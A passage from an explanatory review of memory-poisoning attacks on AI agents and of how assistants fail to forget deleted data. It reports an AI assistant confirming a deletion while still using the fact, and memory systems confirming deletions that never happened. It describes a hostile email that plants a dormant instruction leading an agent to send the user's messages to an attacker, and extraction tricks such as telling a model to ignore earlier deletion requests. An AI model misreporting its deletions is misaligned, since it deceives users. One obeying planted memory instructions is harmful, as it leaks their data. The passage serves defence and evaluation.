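Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection detectors on attacks from MPBench and on harmless text. They then retrained or adapted three of the detectors to detect memory poisoning. In the table, "commands and repetition" covers explicit commands, conditional commands and claims repeated before compaction. "Plausible content" covers attacks that contain no command to save, such as false facts and invented past successes.

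| Detector | All attacks caught | False alarms | Commands and repetition caught | Plausible content caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
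| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor did best, but it missed a third of the attacks and uses a 70-billion-parameter model to read every incoming text. Its false-alarm rate was 1%, so if one incoming text in 1,000 were hostile, it would raise about 15 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Retraining the detectors helped little. PIGuard caught more plausible content but raised far more false alarms, and PromptArmor got slightly worse. No version of any detector caught even half of the plausible content.

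A detector can recognise a command, such as a request to remember something from now on, by its wording. But a false statement about how a company pays its suppliers has the same form as a true one. To catch it, software needs more than the text, such as a trusted record to compare it with or reliable information about who wrote it.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) found the same weakness with hostile emails and calendar invitations. PromptArmor, this time running on GPT-5.4 mini, caught 85% of the messages phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as descriptions or polite requests. DataFilter caught no messages of either kind.

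*SMSR* argues on theoretical grounds that better filters can't fully keep hostile content out, because any fixed filter that judges entries by content alone will accept some fluent false entry. Read literally, this can't be right, because a filter that rejects everything accepts no false entries. The argument is more convincing for filters that let useful text through.

A filter also has to check the content that carries the attack. In tests on nine open-weight models, Leong found that filters on the user's message missed the hostile instruction because it arrived in a retrieved document. Small classifiers that did check the document failed to flag it, while three leading models recognised it as hostile. The document contained an instruction, so the result is little evidence of how well these defences detect false facts.

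### Narrow rules on what the agent may save

A rule about saving to memory can work without recognising hostile text. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on a simulated email assistant. One hostile email planted an instruction that stayed inactive through 100 harmless sessions. When the user then discussed a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, the agent sent the user's message to the attacker. The researchers used software to improve the hostile emails against each combination of memory system and defence, so the results reflect a determined attacker.

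Three of the four defences restrict what enters memory. In one, the agent saves only the user's messages. In another, it saves nothing for the rest of a session once it has read the inbox. The third cuts each entry to 80 characters. The fourth defence lets the agent save any content, but blocks it from sending data after it has read or recalled untrusted content.

The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average success rate on seven kinds of harmless task. "Explicit list" is a list of facts that the agent keeps and loads every time, "conversation search" retrieves passages from past conversations, and "recent history" keeps as much of the conversation as fits in the context window.

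| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Conversation search | Recent history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| Save only the user's messages | Not applicable | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Cut entries to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | Not applicable |
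| Block sending after untrusted content | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

Saving only the user's messages gave the best balance in this test. With conversation search, it cut attacks from 85% to 5% and lowered usefulness by ten points. It can't stop hostile text that arrives in the user's own message, as with the promotional links that Microsoft found. The length limit was the weakest defence. On the explicit list, it made the agent less useful without stopping any more attacks.

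Each attack rate comes from 60 runs, so the difference between 0% and 5% means little. The larger gaps are more reliable, but they apply only to email assistants and one kind of data theft.

### Checks and approval before a write

Rules like these discard useful information along with the hostile text. Torres and colleagues tested a more selective approach, AM-Sentry, on five memory systems and four models. It uses a language model to assess each entry before the agent stores it. With no defence, the agents stored the hostile content in about 98% of attempts, and it changed their later behaviour in about 60%.

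AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness. At the lowest, the model only decides whether an entry might be useful. At the middle level, it gives the entry four scores between 0 and 1: o for how trustworthy its origin is, r for how reliable the information seems, t for how strongly the entry directs the agent, and u for how useful it is likely to be. Ordinary code then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r  and  V = t(1 − o)

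and stores the entry only if its usefulness U is above 0.4 and its vulnerability V is below 0.6. An instruction (t = 1) in an untrusted email (o = 0.2) has a vulnerability of 0.8, so the code rejects it. The same instruction from the user (o = 1) has a vulnerability of 0. The formula measures how far a doubtful source could steer the agent, which is a different question from whether a statement is true.

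At the strictest level, one model checks the entry against a seven-point list, which includes whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. A second model then looks for signs that hostile text manipulated the first model.

Only the strictest level kept most of the hostile content out. At the middle level, 71% still got through in the best result with GPT-5.4 mini. The strictest level admitted an average of 15% with GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A deployer who chooses the cheapest model for this check may therefore get very little protection from it.

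Torres and colleagues also added a screen at retrieval, which drops irrelevant entries, contradictions of trusted information, and instructions from untrusted sources. With both the screen and the strictest level, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three hosted models and 20% of the time on Llama. These low rates are encouraging, but the attackers didn't know about the defence, unlike those in Trojan Hippo, so the results don't show how AM-Sentry would perform against someone who had studied it. The researchers also chose the weights in their formulas by intuition.

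A person can do the check instead of a model, as in Hermes when the user turns on approval. Users know whether they stated a preference, which no text filter can determine. They are less able to judge a claim about a supplier's bank details, especially if the approval request doesn't show which email it came from. Frequent requests would also encourage people to approve without reading. Approval therefore makes most sense for a few consequential entries, such as payment details, forwarding rules and new skills.

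### Signatures and lineage

Source labels also need protection, because they don't help if an attacker can forge them. SMSR protects stored entries with a cryptographic tag that the server calculates from the text, the session identifier, the time and a secret key. At retrieval, the software ignores any entry without a valid tag. In tests with false company policies, this reduced the success rate of attacks by someone writing directly to the database from 93–100% to zero.

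The guarantee depends on the key staying secret, and it protects only against entries that bypass the agent. If the agent reads a hostile email and saves a false fact, the server tags that fact like any other, so a valid tag shows only that an entry came through the proper route, not that its content is trustworthy.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses this by also recording each memory's lineage, the earlier items it came from. The writer of each entry, such as the user or the agent, signs it with their own key, and the software adds it to a log that reveals any later change. The software also records the entry's parents, as in the door-code example, and gives each link a weight w for how much the parent influenced the new text.

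Every entry has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry takes the worst level among its influential parents:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

Here c is the new entry and τ is a threshold that the deployer sets. The stranger's email about forwarding invoices, for example, has level 3. If the agent summarises it and later turns the summary into a preference, both entries also get level 3, even though the agent wrote and signed them. The agent can still use them to answer questions. But if it tries to send an invoice to the address in the preference, the software blocks it because the address came from an external source.

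Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of steps and sessions if every link has a weight above the threshold. The proof assumes that the attacker can't obtain the signing keys or alter the software or the model. The system must also record every relevant parent and not underestimate its influence, which is harder to ensure in practice. The simplest method gives full weight to everything in the context window, which misses few links but marks many harmless entries as untrusted. Deployers can also refuse sensitive actions that are based on entries with no recorded parents. In the researchers' analysis, this stricter setting blocked one of four harmless workflows, a user's own saved instruction to send an email.

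The evidence for MemLineage is thin. In scripted tests of three attacks, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three, but these tests check the mechanism and don't estimate a success rate. With a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack worked in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%. The checks take less than a millisecond. The deployer's main work is labelling sources and recording parents correctly.

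### Limits on what a retrieved entry can do

Once a hostile entry is in the prompt, a written warning gives little protection. Leong added security rules to the system prompt, including one against sending email to addresses that the user hadn't supplied in the current session. The attack still succeeded in 77.8% of runs. Of the six defences Leong compared, only removing the tool that recalls memories worked. It stopped the attack on eight of the nine models, but it also removes most of the benefit of storing memories.

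Das and colleagues instead leave recall in place and have the software limit what the agent can do afterwards. Their fourth defence works as follows:

1. A session becomes "tainted" when the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted entry, and it stays tainted until it ends.
2. Every entry that the agent writes during a tainted session is tainted too.
3. The software blocks all tools that send data out of a tainted session.

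The agent must retrieve the planted instruction before it can act on it, and retrieving it taints the session, so the software blocks the email. This holds however the model behaves, so the 0% in the table follows from the design rather than from chance. The guarantee requires the taint label to follow the content through every write. It covers only the sending of data, so a false memory can still distort an answer.

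SMSR takes a statistical approach to poisoned entries that carry a valid tag. The software retrieves m candidate entries and draws several random samples of k entries from them. The model answers the question once for each sample, a second model judges each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the majority verdict decides which answer the user gets. If t of the candidates carry poison, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

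p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 candidates, one poisoned entry and samples of five, p is 0.75. Each sample thus has a 25% chance of containing the poison, and the chance that at least three of five samples contain it is 10.4%. SMSR certifies this figure as the worst case. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time.

The certificate weakens quickly as poisoned entries accumulate. The worst case rises to 40.2% when two of the 20 candidates are poisoned and 68.4% when three are. Yang and colleagues found that agents often copy hostile content into later entries, so accumulation is a practical concern. A small store is also harder to protect. The attack succeeded in 37.8% of trials when the store held ten genuine entries and one poisoned entry.

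The method also relies on the judge, and the test scenarios specified both the correct answer and the attacker's answer, which a deployer wouldn't normally have. A judge that could reliably recognise malicious answers without that information could block them, so no vote would be needed. Each question also takes five answers and five verdicts instead of one answer, which is a lot of extra computation for what the certificate covers.

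### Monitoring the store, and OWASP's ASI06

OWASP lists memory and context poisoning as ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The entry's co-lead says the central problem is that an agent carries untrusted input forward instead of only processing it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's summary, recommends five controls: validating content before a write, separating memory by user and customer, scoring entries by their source, letting unverified entries expire, and having a person review high-risk recalls.

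The studies above test versions of write validation and source tracking. Separating customers' memories stops one customer's poisoned entry from reaching another customer, but doesn't keep hostile content out. Expiry limits how long an entry can do harm. The Trojan Hippo attack still worked after 100 harmless sessions, so entries would have to expire quickly, or the agent would have to verify them before using them for anything important.

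*OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes another OWASP project for this threat, an open-source layer between an agent and its memory store that screens every read and write with a set of detectors and a policy file. The software was released on 1 June 2026, according to Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*. One of the software's checks compares entries with stored hashes, short fingerprints of the data, to find changes made outside the normal route. This check suits attacks like MemoryTrap, in which an install script overwrote the memory files, but it can't show whether an entry that the agent wrote in the normal way is true.

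Dash and colleagues suggest that monitoring should compare entries with what the agent has permission to do, instead of with a list of known attacks. For example, a monitor could flag any entry that mentions an outside address the agent has no authority to contact. This would catch a stranger's forwarding rule regardless of its wording, but would miss a false claim that leads to no forbidden action.

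### Do strict rules make memory useless?

People want an agent with memory so that it can learn from their emails and documents, and strict rules limit that learning. An assistant that forgets everything it reads in the inbox is safer, but it can't remember a deadline that a client sent by email.

The Trojan Hippo results support part of this objection. Averages hide the problem, so Das and colleagues also calculated the harmonic mean of the success rates u₁ to uₙ on the different kinds of task:

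H = n / (1/u₁ + … + 1/uₙ)

The harmonic mean (H) is set to zero if the agent fails completely at any one kind of task. With conversation search, saving nothing after reading the inbox left an average usefulness of 71% but a harmonic mean of zero, because the agent could no longer recall anything from sessions in which it had read email. Blocking sending produced the same two scores, because the agent could no longer read an email and then reply to it. A user who mainly wants help with replies would find such an assistant close to useless.

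But the same table shows that memory is still useful under strict rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 18% on these tasks with no memory and 51% to 71% under the strictest rule. When Mem0 stored only the user's messages, success on two kinds of email task even rose by 42 percentage points, apparently because the agent's own replies had been cluttering the memory. But the same restriction hurt performance on tasks that depend on the agent's earlier suggestions. With conversation search, success on those fell from 95% to 25%.

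More selective defences reduced answer quality less in the published tests. With AM-Sentry, most models using A-MEM lost at most about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 score of how closely their answers matched a reference. Llama lost more because it rejected many legitimate memories. The test covered one simulated working week. SMSR's combined defence reduced correct answers to ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

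Ouyang and Hou most directly measured the benefit of a more precise defence. They set up 13 harmless tasks in which trusted and untrusted material appeared together, such as paying a genuine bill while a stranger's note was also in the prompt. A rule that blocked sensitive actions whenever untrusted text was present prevented all 13. A rule that checked the source of each important detail, such as the recipient and the amount, let the agent complete nine and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied. Where the attacker had changed a detail, the software replaced it with the value from the bill. The test supplied the labels that identified the bill as trustworthy, but a real deployer would have to get them from a bank or an accounts system.

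How much a strict rule reduces an agent's usefulness therefore depends mostly on what the agent is for. A research assistant that never sends anything loses almost nothing if the software blocks sending. An assistant that mainly answers email would do better to save only the user's messages and require approval for new recipients. In the deployment profiles that Das and colleagues compared, saving nothing after reading the inbox worked best for users who mostly wanted recall, and saving only the user's messages worked best for those who mostly wanted help with email.

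## What happens when a user asks an agent to forget?

Suppose Alice wants her assistant to forget her door code. She can ask it to in the conversation, delete the entry on a settings page, or delete the chat in which she first mentioned the code. Each method acts on a different copy of the code.

Asking an agent to forget something adds another message to the conversation. The agent forgets it only if the model, or the software around it, treats that message as a deletion request and deletes the right entries. Users can also delete a saved memory in the settings, but this normally leaves the chat it came from. In ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, deleting the chat does not delete any memory the assistant saved from it.

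### What ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini offer

Alice can ask ChatGPT to forget a saved memory or delete it herself in the settings. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, either step stops ChatGPT from using the memory for future personalisation but leaves every mention of it in past chats. To remove the code completely, she also has to check the memory summary, her archived chats, the files in her Library and any connected apps, such as Gmail. Disconnecting an app stops ChatGPT from reading it again but doesn't delete conversations that already used its content.

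Two of ChatGPT's memory controls are easy to misread. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in the summary but not past chats, so ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user turns memory on again.

Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it. Switching the feature off stops Copilot from using the memory but doesn't delete it. Copilot also infers details from past chats. If the user deletes every chat that mentioned a fact, Microsoft promises to delete all traces of that fact from the inferred details within seven days. The user can also switch off personalisation from chat history, which deletes all the inferred details after 30 days. If the user switches it on again within those 30 days, Microsoft cancels the deletion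 and the details return.

If an administrator sets a rule to delete Copilot chats after three months, the rule doesn't apply to memories, which Copilot keeps in a hidden folder in each user's mailbox. Administrators can search for and delete individual memories there, but the audit log doesn't record changes to memory, so they can't use it to check whether or when a user deleted something.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that when a user deletes a chat in the current version of Claude, the memory entries stay until the user deletes them separately. In the older version of memory, which some Enterprise customers may still have, deleting a chat also removed it from Claude's summary of the user within a day. Users who relied on the old behaviour could easily miss the extra step.

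Claude users can delete a topic in the settings or tell Claude to forget something, which takes effect from the next conversation. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, so Alice would also have to delete any chat that contains the information or turn off the search. Pausing memory doesn't delete anything. Resetting it permanently deletes all memories, including those of separate projects.

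People who use Gemini with a personal account can delete their chats, but Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* says that people with work or school accounts can't, because an administrator controls their activity. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini remembered from a connected app to start by deleting all chats that contain it.

The table shows what each action does and how long it takes, according to the companies' help pages.

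| Assistant | Action | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Delete a saved memory | No further use in personalisation | Mentions in past chats; logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT | Delete a chat | Gone from the account at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Saved memories and separately saved files |
| ChatGPT | Turn off "Reference chat history" | Information remembered from chats gone within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
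| Copilot | Delete every chat that mentions a fact | Inferred details gone within 7 days | Saved memories |
| Copilot | Turn off personalisation from chat history | Inferred details gone after 30 days, unless the user turns it on again | Saved memories |
| Claude | Delete a chat | Gone from the history at once and from back-end storage within 30 days | Memory entries made from the chat |
| Gemini | Turn off "Keep Activity" | New chats no longer appear in the activity list | New chats for up to 72 hours |

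Some data last longer than these periods. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* makes exceptions for chats that OpenAI has already separated from the user's identity and for security or legal obligations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives more detail for consumer accounts. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, the company may keep the chat for two years and the safety scores for seven. It keeps data that users submit as feedback for five years. If the user allows training, it may also keep de-identified chats for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from models that Anthropic has trained.

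Google's March 2025 policy had a similar exception. Deleting Gemini activity didn't delete chats that human reviewers had seen, and Google kept those for up to three years, separately from the user's account. Alice can't find or remove such copies from a settings page. They matter mainly for privacy, because the assistant doesn't load them into later prompts.

### Facts that came back

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) tested the deletion controls of three of these assistants in August 2026. A user shared a fact with ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and then asked it to forget the fact. ChatGPT used the fact again in the next exchange.

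A Microsoft 365 Copilot user deleted a fact from the saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain the information, but later referred to it because it was still in the chat history. The reply was accurate about the saved memories but misled the user about the chat history.

In the Gemini test, the user said they lived in Paris, asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums, and then deleted the two exchanges that named the city. Gemini's remaining replies still mentioned the Seine and the Louvre. When the user asked for a job application paragraph that included a preferred city, Gemini chose Paris. The conversation took place outside France, so the user's real location doesn't explain the answer.

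These conversations show that an assistant can confirm a deletion and still use the fact, and that the fact can affect replies that never state it. Because each is a single conversation, they can't show how often each product fails. The companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports.

A larger experiment tested whether asking a model to forget a fact works when earlier messages stay in memory. Ohrimenko gave two small OpenAI models facts about 100 invented people, then asked them to remove one fact about each person. The models had instructions to comply with such requests. Before the requests, both models answered every question about these facts correctly. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 nano still answered 96% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 nano answered 98.5%.

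On a second set of 40 longer facts, GPT-5 nano's score rose from 89% to 95% after the requests to forget. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests repeated the facts, which put them closer to the questions in the prompt. Larger models might follow the instruction better, but any system that stores the request as an ordinary message adds another copy of what the user wanted to remove. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore leaves deletion requests out of its store.

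### How to tell forgetting from never having known

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested memory systems on a much larger scale with a benchmark called BEMULA. It has 50 invented dialogues, each spread over several sessions, with 135 requests to forget and 1,742 test questions. The requests are of six types:

| Type | Requests | Example of what the user wants to remove |
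|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 32 | A medical examination in a certain month |
| Several facts | 23 | A study plan and a favourite cycling route |
| Category | 26 | All financial information |
| Inference | 13 | How long the user has lived at an address, which the user never stated |
| Period | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
| Replacement | 21 | Old restaurant preferences, in favour of a new one |

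If a test asks about the fact after the request and counts any answer that doesn't reveal it as a success, a system can pass by never having stored the fact, wiping its whole memory, or refusing every question.

Xie and colleagues therefore made a second version of each dialogue, identical except that small talk replaces the request and the assistant's confirmation. A system earns credit for forgetting a fact only if it can still state that fact in this control version. In their notation, question i earns

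z̃ᵢ = zᵢ ∧ cᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the answer after the request is right, and cᵢ is 1 if the system also passes the matching control question. For a deleted fact, the right answer is that the information is unavailable. Other questions test whether unrelated facts survived and whether the system can still learn a new fact of the same kind. Another group tests whether the deleted fact can still be extracted, for example by asking indirectly, guessing it in a yes-or-no question or telling the model to ignore earlier deletion requests.

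The overall score combines four averages: F for forgetting, A for resisting extraction, P for preserving other facts and L for learning new ones.

Score = √(F × A) × √(P × L)

The score is zero if any of the four is zero, so a system that deletes everything does no better than one that deletes nothing. The highest score was 31.0%.

### Almost no request passed every test

The researchers tested six memory systems and a model that received the whole transcript. A set-up passed a request only if it correctly answered every question about that request and three about unrelated facts in the same dialogue. LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, passing two of the 135 requests (1.5%). Two other set-ups passed one request each, and the rest passed none.

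The table shows the averages behind these results for the two stronger models. Each figure is the share of questions that earned credit.

| System | GPT-5.6 Luna: forgot | GPT-5.6 Luna: kept other facts | GPT-5.6 Luna: resisted extraction | DeepSeek: forgot | DeepSeek: kept other facts | DeepSeek: resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% |
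| Naive RAG | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 11.8% |
| LangMem | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% |
| Mem0 | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% | 17.0% | 86.7% | 12.6% |
| A-MEM | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| LightMem | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% | 12.9% | 94.0% | 10.4% |
| SimpleMem | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% | 17.9% | 84.7% | 20.0% |

Pass rates are near zero partly because the rule is very strict. On average, a system had to answer about 15 questions correctly to pass a request. A system with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would pass only about a fifth of requests. A request also fails if an extraction question doesn't draw out the fact in the control version, because the system then gets no credit for withholding it later. The extraction columns therefore understate how often systems withheld the fact. The forgetting scores are better evidence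 of the problem, and even the best of them is only 53.6%.

### Why the systems failed

In most of the systems, the request never led to a deletion. Naive RAG, which stores every message and searches for relevant ones, embedded the request like any other message. LightMem revises its entries only offline, after the dialogue, and SimpleMem never edits a note once it has written it. Mem0 can delete facts when it processes a new message, but it rarely did so here, and its wrong answers usually repeated the value it had been asked to forget word for word. The assistant in the dialogue had still confirmed each deletion, so a real user would have had no reason to check.

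A-MEM can't delete a note, but it can rewrite one when a related message arrives, which probably explains its better forgetting scores. On the two stronger models, all the systems handled replacement requests fairly well, giving the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value often remained in memory, and no system earned credit on more than 30.5% of the extraction questions about it.

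Like Mem0, LangMem can remove entries during the conversation, though the researchers had to switch this function on. It can delete only the notes that its search returns for the current batch of messages, so it misses other notes that contain the same fact. On GPT-5.6 Luna, its forgetting score fell from 66.7% in the shortest dialogues to 21.9% in the longest. It also deleted facts nobody had asked it to remove, including a user's street address. It scored 20% for keeping other facts, but this exaggerates the damage because, with that model, LangMem had stored only about half of the target facts even in the control dialogues.

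Deleting by similarity can also miss facts that should go and remove facts that should stay. In one of Ohrimenko's tests, software deleted every message whose embedding was close enough to the request. At one setting, the model could still answer 9% of questions about the facts it was meant to forget, and its accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 86%. A looser setting removed more of the unwanted facts but cut accuracy on the others to 25.8%.

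When the model received the whole transcript, it had no memory store to edit, so it could only obey the deletion request or ignore it. With DeepSeek, this set-up had the highest forgetting score in the test, but partly because the model also refused questions about facts it hadn't been asked to forget. It answered 81 of the 150 questions about unrelated facts wrongly, and in 66 of those it said it didn't have the information, though the answer was in its prompt. Anyone who asked only about the deleted fact would have mistaken this for successful forgetting. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same set-up earned credit on only 9.7% of the questions that told the model to disregard earlier deletion requests.

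Extracting deleted values from the memory stores seldom required such tricks. With Mem0 on GPT-5.6 Luna, an indirect question recovered the deleted value almost every time. Deployers who test their own agents should therefore start a new session, ask about the deleted fact in several ways, and also ask about something the agent is supposed to remember.

### What BEMULA doesn't measure

A language model wrote all the benchmark's dialogues through a single pipeline. Real users may be vaguer, or may correct an assistant that misunderstands them. Another model graded the answers, but this seems a smaller concern because a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98. Only 13 requests were about inferences, so comparisons between types of request are rough. The benchmark also excludes agents that use tools, and these agents can leave the fact a user wants forgotten in caches, logs or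 other services.

The main limitation is that the researchers never called a delete function themselves, because they wanted to know whether a system acts on a request in plain language. Their results therefore don't show that a direct delete command fails, or that deleting through the settings pages of ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini fails. A deployer could have the software recognise a request to forget, show the user the matching entries and delete those the user confirms, instead of leaving the decision to the memory system.

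## What survives a delete command, and what would erase it?

A delete command that works as designed can still leave information behind in two ways. The deleted text or its embedding can remain in a file after the agent's searches stop returning it. The agent can also keep memories derived from the deleted message, such as a summary it wrote and can still load. Recovering the data left in storage requires access to the files, but anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to get a derived memory by asking. The two need separate remedies, because overwriting the deleted message on disk doesn't change a summary of it, and deleting the summary can leave the summary's text on disk.

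### Deleted text in database files

Several of the agents and memory layers described earlier use SQLite. According to SQLite's documentation, deleting content usually doesn't erase it. SQLite marks the space as available for reuse, and the old text stays there until new data overwrites it. When Ameur and colleagues deleted 35 messages from a SQLite database in the ordinary way, they still found all 35 secrets in the raw bytes of the files.

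In SQLite, the VACUUM command cleans traces of deleted content out of the database, and the secure_delete setting overwrites content with zeros when it is deleted. The setting's default varies between SQLite builds. The Android change *enable secure_delete by default* turned it on in the system's own copy of SQLite for every app that doesn't opt out.

Overwriting can still miss copies. Flash storage spreads writes across the chip to reduce wear, so the zeros may be written elsewhere, leaving the old text in place, where a program with direct access to the device could read it. *Secure delete in SQLite* shows that deleted text stays in the write-ahead log, a separate file of recent changes, until the software truncates that file. The secure-delete setting also skips full-text search tables, which an agent that searches its notes by exact words may have, unless the developer changes another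 option.

### Deleted embeddings in vector indexes

Vector databases often use logical deletion, which marks a record as deleted so that searches skip it but leaves its data on disk. They do this because it is faster than removing the record. A common type of index, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to its nearest neighbours, and searches follow these links. Removing an embedding would require repairing the links around it.

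Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, loaded 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each of three systems and then deleted 500. The results differed in strength:

- **ChromaDB** returned nothing for the deleted records, but its files stayed the same size. The researchers read all 500 embeddings from the index file, almost exactly as they had been.
- **FAISS**, a search library, has no delete function for the type of index they tested, so an application can only hide records itself. The researchers extracted all 5,000 embeddings.
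- **Weaviate** uses a file format that they couldn't read. They inferred that the embeddings were still there because the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. This shows that deleting added data, but it is weak evidence about the old embeddings.

The researchers used Vec2Text to turn embeddings back into text. The tool generates a draft, computes its embedding and revises the draft to bring that embedding closer to the original one. They tested it on a separate set of 98 biographies of living people. It recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings.

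The reconstructed texts were rough. Those of the Wikipedia passages scored 0.207 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the originals. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the embeddings, the reconstructions still scored about 0.07, because any two fluent texts share some words. Chance is unlikely to explain the recovered names, however. In a test on 1,000 synthetic medical records, the tool recovered 49.9% of the patients' surnames from deleted embeddings and none from 200 random ones.

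How much an attacker can recover depends on the data and the tool. Vec2Text recovered no dates of birth or record numbers from the same medical records, and it recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers trained it on medical text. An attacker who can guess the form of a sentence may still recover a numerical secret by testing candidates against the stored embedding. Ameur and colleagues gave an attacker 100 versions of each secret sentence, only one of which had the right number and name. Using the deleted embeddings, the attacker identified the right version for 26 of 35 secrets. Finding a code among all possible codes would be harder than picking it from 100 candidates.

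Rebuilding the index from the remaining records removes deleted embeddings from the current file, but not from copies made earlier. Chakraborttii and colleagues got reconstructions of the same quality from a backup as from the live index. Unless the data were already encrypted, a deleted embedding can be recovered until every backup containing it is gone.

### Mem0's history table

In both cases above, the software leaves old data behind because removing it takes extra work. Ameur and colleagues read the code of Mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that its delete operation instead makes a new copy. It writes the deleted memory's text to a history table in the unencrypted second database that Mem0 keeps beside its vector store. VACUUM doesn't remove this copy, because the database treats the row as current.

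The researchers ran Mem0 with its default storage on six messages, two of which contained secrets (a door code, a building manager's name and a confirmation number). Mem0 wrote 11 memories. The researchers searched for each topic they wanted to remove and deleted every match, three memories in all. No live memory then mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. In a longer run with 60 messages and a larger model, Mem0 deleted 20 memories on request but kept six secrets in the history table.

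Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely* presents deletion as a way to satisfy users' legal erasure requests. It tells developers to verify the deletion by searching again or checking the dashboard and logs. In the six-message test, a new search would have found nothing, and the developer would have concluded that the secrets were gone. Separate guidance from Mem0 warns that deleting from the memory layer doesn't reach conversation logs, analytics, uploaded files, backups or model-training pipelines. This advice is good but omits the history table, which is part of the memory layer.

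Deleting a memory in Mem0 may also make an older version of the same fact visible again. According to Mem0's release notes, *SDK & Tools* (2026), a new memory can supersede an older one without removing it. Since May 2026, developers have been able to delete the whole chain of versions with an option called delete_linked, but it is off by default. Until a fix in June, even Mem0's reset function left stored messages behind.

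### What the agent wrote before the deletion

A derived memory is often easier to exploit than a leftover embedding, because the agent itself reads it out. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, let the software summarize its records, and deleted the record that contained the code. They then asked the agent one plain question about the code. As a control, they ran the same steps with an agent that had never seen the code, to rule out guessing or general knowledge as the source of a correct answer.

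With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, asking the question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of data. The code never appeared in the controls. The summary in this test was all the records joined together, so it repeated the deleted record word for word. In a quarter of the cases, the code was split across several records, and asking the question never recovered it. One surviving summary can be enough to leak a deleted detail, but a real summary might leave that detail out.

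A split code can still leak if the model has a rule for joining the parts. In another test, the memory held the three parts of a code in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them, so a search of the store for the exact code would have found nothing. Three models reconstructed the full code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out one part, no model produced the full code, though the models often repeated the other two parts.

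Anyone testing a deletion should search the model's whole reply. Two of the models in the study seemed to reveal nothing because they put the secret in a field that the scoring software didn't read, but their full replies contained it in about three-quarters of cases. The test itself can also restore the secret, so testing on a copy of the memory is safer. When the software saved what Qwen had just revealed, a new session recalled the secret in all 76 cases where the question had worked, compared with 64 when the software saved nothing. The other two models showed no such consistent effect.

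Removing every summary built from the deleted record and rebuilding it from the remaining records reduced recovery to zero. The benchmark had a complete list of which records went into each summary. Real systems often lack such a list. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that condenses its memories without recording their sources has already lost the links a deletion would need to follow.

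### Why everything the writer saw counts as a parent

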